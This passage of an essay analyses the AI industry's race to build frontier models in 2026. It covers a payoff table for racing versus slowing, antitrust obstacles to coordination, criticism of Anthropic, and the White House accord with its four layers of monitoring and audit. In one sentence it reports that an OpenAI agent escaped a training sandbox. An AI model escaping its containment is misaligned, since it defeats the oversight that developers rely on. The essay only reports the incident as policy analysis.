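| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by slowing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had slowed.

A law can change this by fining companies that race. Racing always gains a company 1 point, so if regulators catch every offender, a fine of more than 1 point makes slowing the better choice. If they catch only half, the fine has to be more than 2 points.

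Executives who believe their own warnings may face an easier problem. Suppose A thinks racing alone is so dangerous that its payoff is only 2, even with the market to itself. A would then prefer to slow down as long as B does too, and proof that B has slowed would be more useful to A than a fine. Embedded evaluators could supply that proof. But with five or six serious competitors, one company that cares less about the danger could set the others racing.

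The companies' actions in 2026 fit this picture fairly well. They made only small sacrifices. OpenAI said that in September it had paused the training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both asked for rules that would bind their rivals too. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, an account of Altman's presentation to his staff on three pacing proposals, predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree.

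American antitrust law makes a private agreement harder still. The Sherman Act forbids agreements among competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to delay better products looks a lot like one. A safety rationale may not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. Amodei acknowledged that some useful coordination was "legally challenging" and would need the government's support. Congress could remove the problem by requiring the limits by law or by granting an exemption. Pachocki suggested that each laboratory adopt the common limits individually, which is legally safer than signing a contract, though a court might still infer an agreement.

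China is the other obstacle, because American companies would lose some of their lead if they all slowed down and Chinese companies did not. Amodei wanted to protect the lead with stricter chip controls, and argued that it was large enough to allow time for reasonable precautions. If the lead is nine months, a slowdown that reduces it by three months leaves six, and a second leaves three, so this argument supports a limited delay much better than an indefinite one. The United States would also be asking China to cooperate on safety while trying to deny it chips, and Chinese officials may see no reason to accept both.

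### Words and conduct

Many critics thought the companies' behaviour contradicted what they were asking for. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition made AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to go public. Altman and Musk had both responded favourably to the September essay. This led Karpf to ask whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

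On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, along with some people who want AI to advance faster. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

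The factual part of the accusation is hard to deny. Anthropic had said that it met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up its research, and Amodei admitted in November that a company at the front of the field accelerates it. He argued that this was worth accepting for the sake of a "race to the top", in which a leading company makes good practices attractive to its rivals. For example, job candidates tell other companies that they chose Anthropic for its safety work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answered that the acceleration is not worth accepting if the leading company's practices are still inadequate, since rivals then copy both the practices and the speed.

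None of this makes the requests wrong. The payoff table shows how a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still race until they do. But the same logic can excuse almost anything, so a better test of sincerity is what a company gives up while it waits for a law. In February, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause, and in November it delayed a model. The delay is a real sacrifice, but it came eleven days after the company raised about $81 billion from investors, and it is far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had said would greatly reduce the risk.

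### The response in Washington and London

In June 2026 Trump issued an executive order that Amodei welcomed as an incremental step towards a greater role for government, but testing remained voluntary. In August the administration and the companies discussed a voluntary framework. In September Trump rejected calls for new restrictions and promised not to hinder the industry's growth. Congress had not passed even a disclosure law, and it passed nothing on testing or the pace of development.

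On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading, because Trump had that day ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" wherever they used to say "artificial intelligence". The accord covers current frontier models and has nothing to do with a ban on superintelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Amodei, Musk, Brockman of OpenAI, Huang of Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sundar Pichai of Google. Their companies undertook to have four layers of control:

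1. systems that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, covering cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and that keep it from breaking into other computers;
2. an internal team that checks whether those systems work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

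The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards. The accord specifies who checks whom in more detail than the voluntary promises of 2023 and 2024, and it applies during training, when OpenAI's agents had caused trouble. But none of the four layers sets a level of danger at which a company must stop, and the accord created no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. He also described it as "almost like a constitution" (Guardian, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Announces Vague ‘Morally Binding’ AI Deal*, 2026).

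Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Vance told the gathering that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). That was milder than his Paris speech, but the policy on binding rules was much the same.

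The accord may still prove useful. Altman presented OpenAI's perplexity figures as a contribution to the common standards the accord calls for. The president's signature makes a federal antitrust case over the companies' meetings unlikely, although state attorneys general and private firms can also bring such cases. The accord also states that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense, and legislators now have a list of measures that six large companies have already accepted.

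Andy Burnham, by then Britain's prime minister, called for a pact on AI. Britain has some influence because Google DeepMind is based in London, but a pact without the American and Chinese governments would leave out most frontier developers. Altman had told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards. The most concrete step between governments was a smaller one, an agreement between the White House and China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei praised.

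The November elections made a federal law more likely, although Democrats will still need Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. Outside audits look like the easiest part to pass, because Illinois already requires them from 2028, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act includes them and the accord's signatories have agreed to them. A power to block models is also possible, since Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating over one in September.

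Whether federal law should override state law may be harder to settle than testing. In 2025 Amodei accepted that a national standard could replace state transparency laws. By November 2026 he wanted a federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas and companies still liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Republican negotiators want a federal law partly because it would override state laws.

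The demand for slower development is the least likely to pass Congress, because a waiting period or capability limit would directly hold back the companies that Trump has promised not to hinder. California may act first. Newsom's November recommendations would let officials cap recursive self-improvement, and his successor takes office in January.
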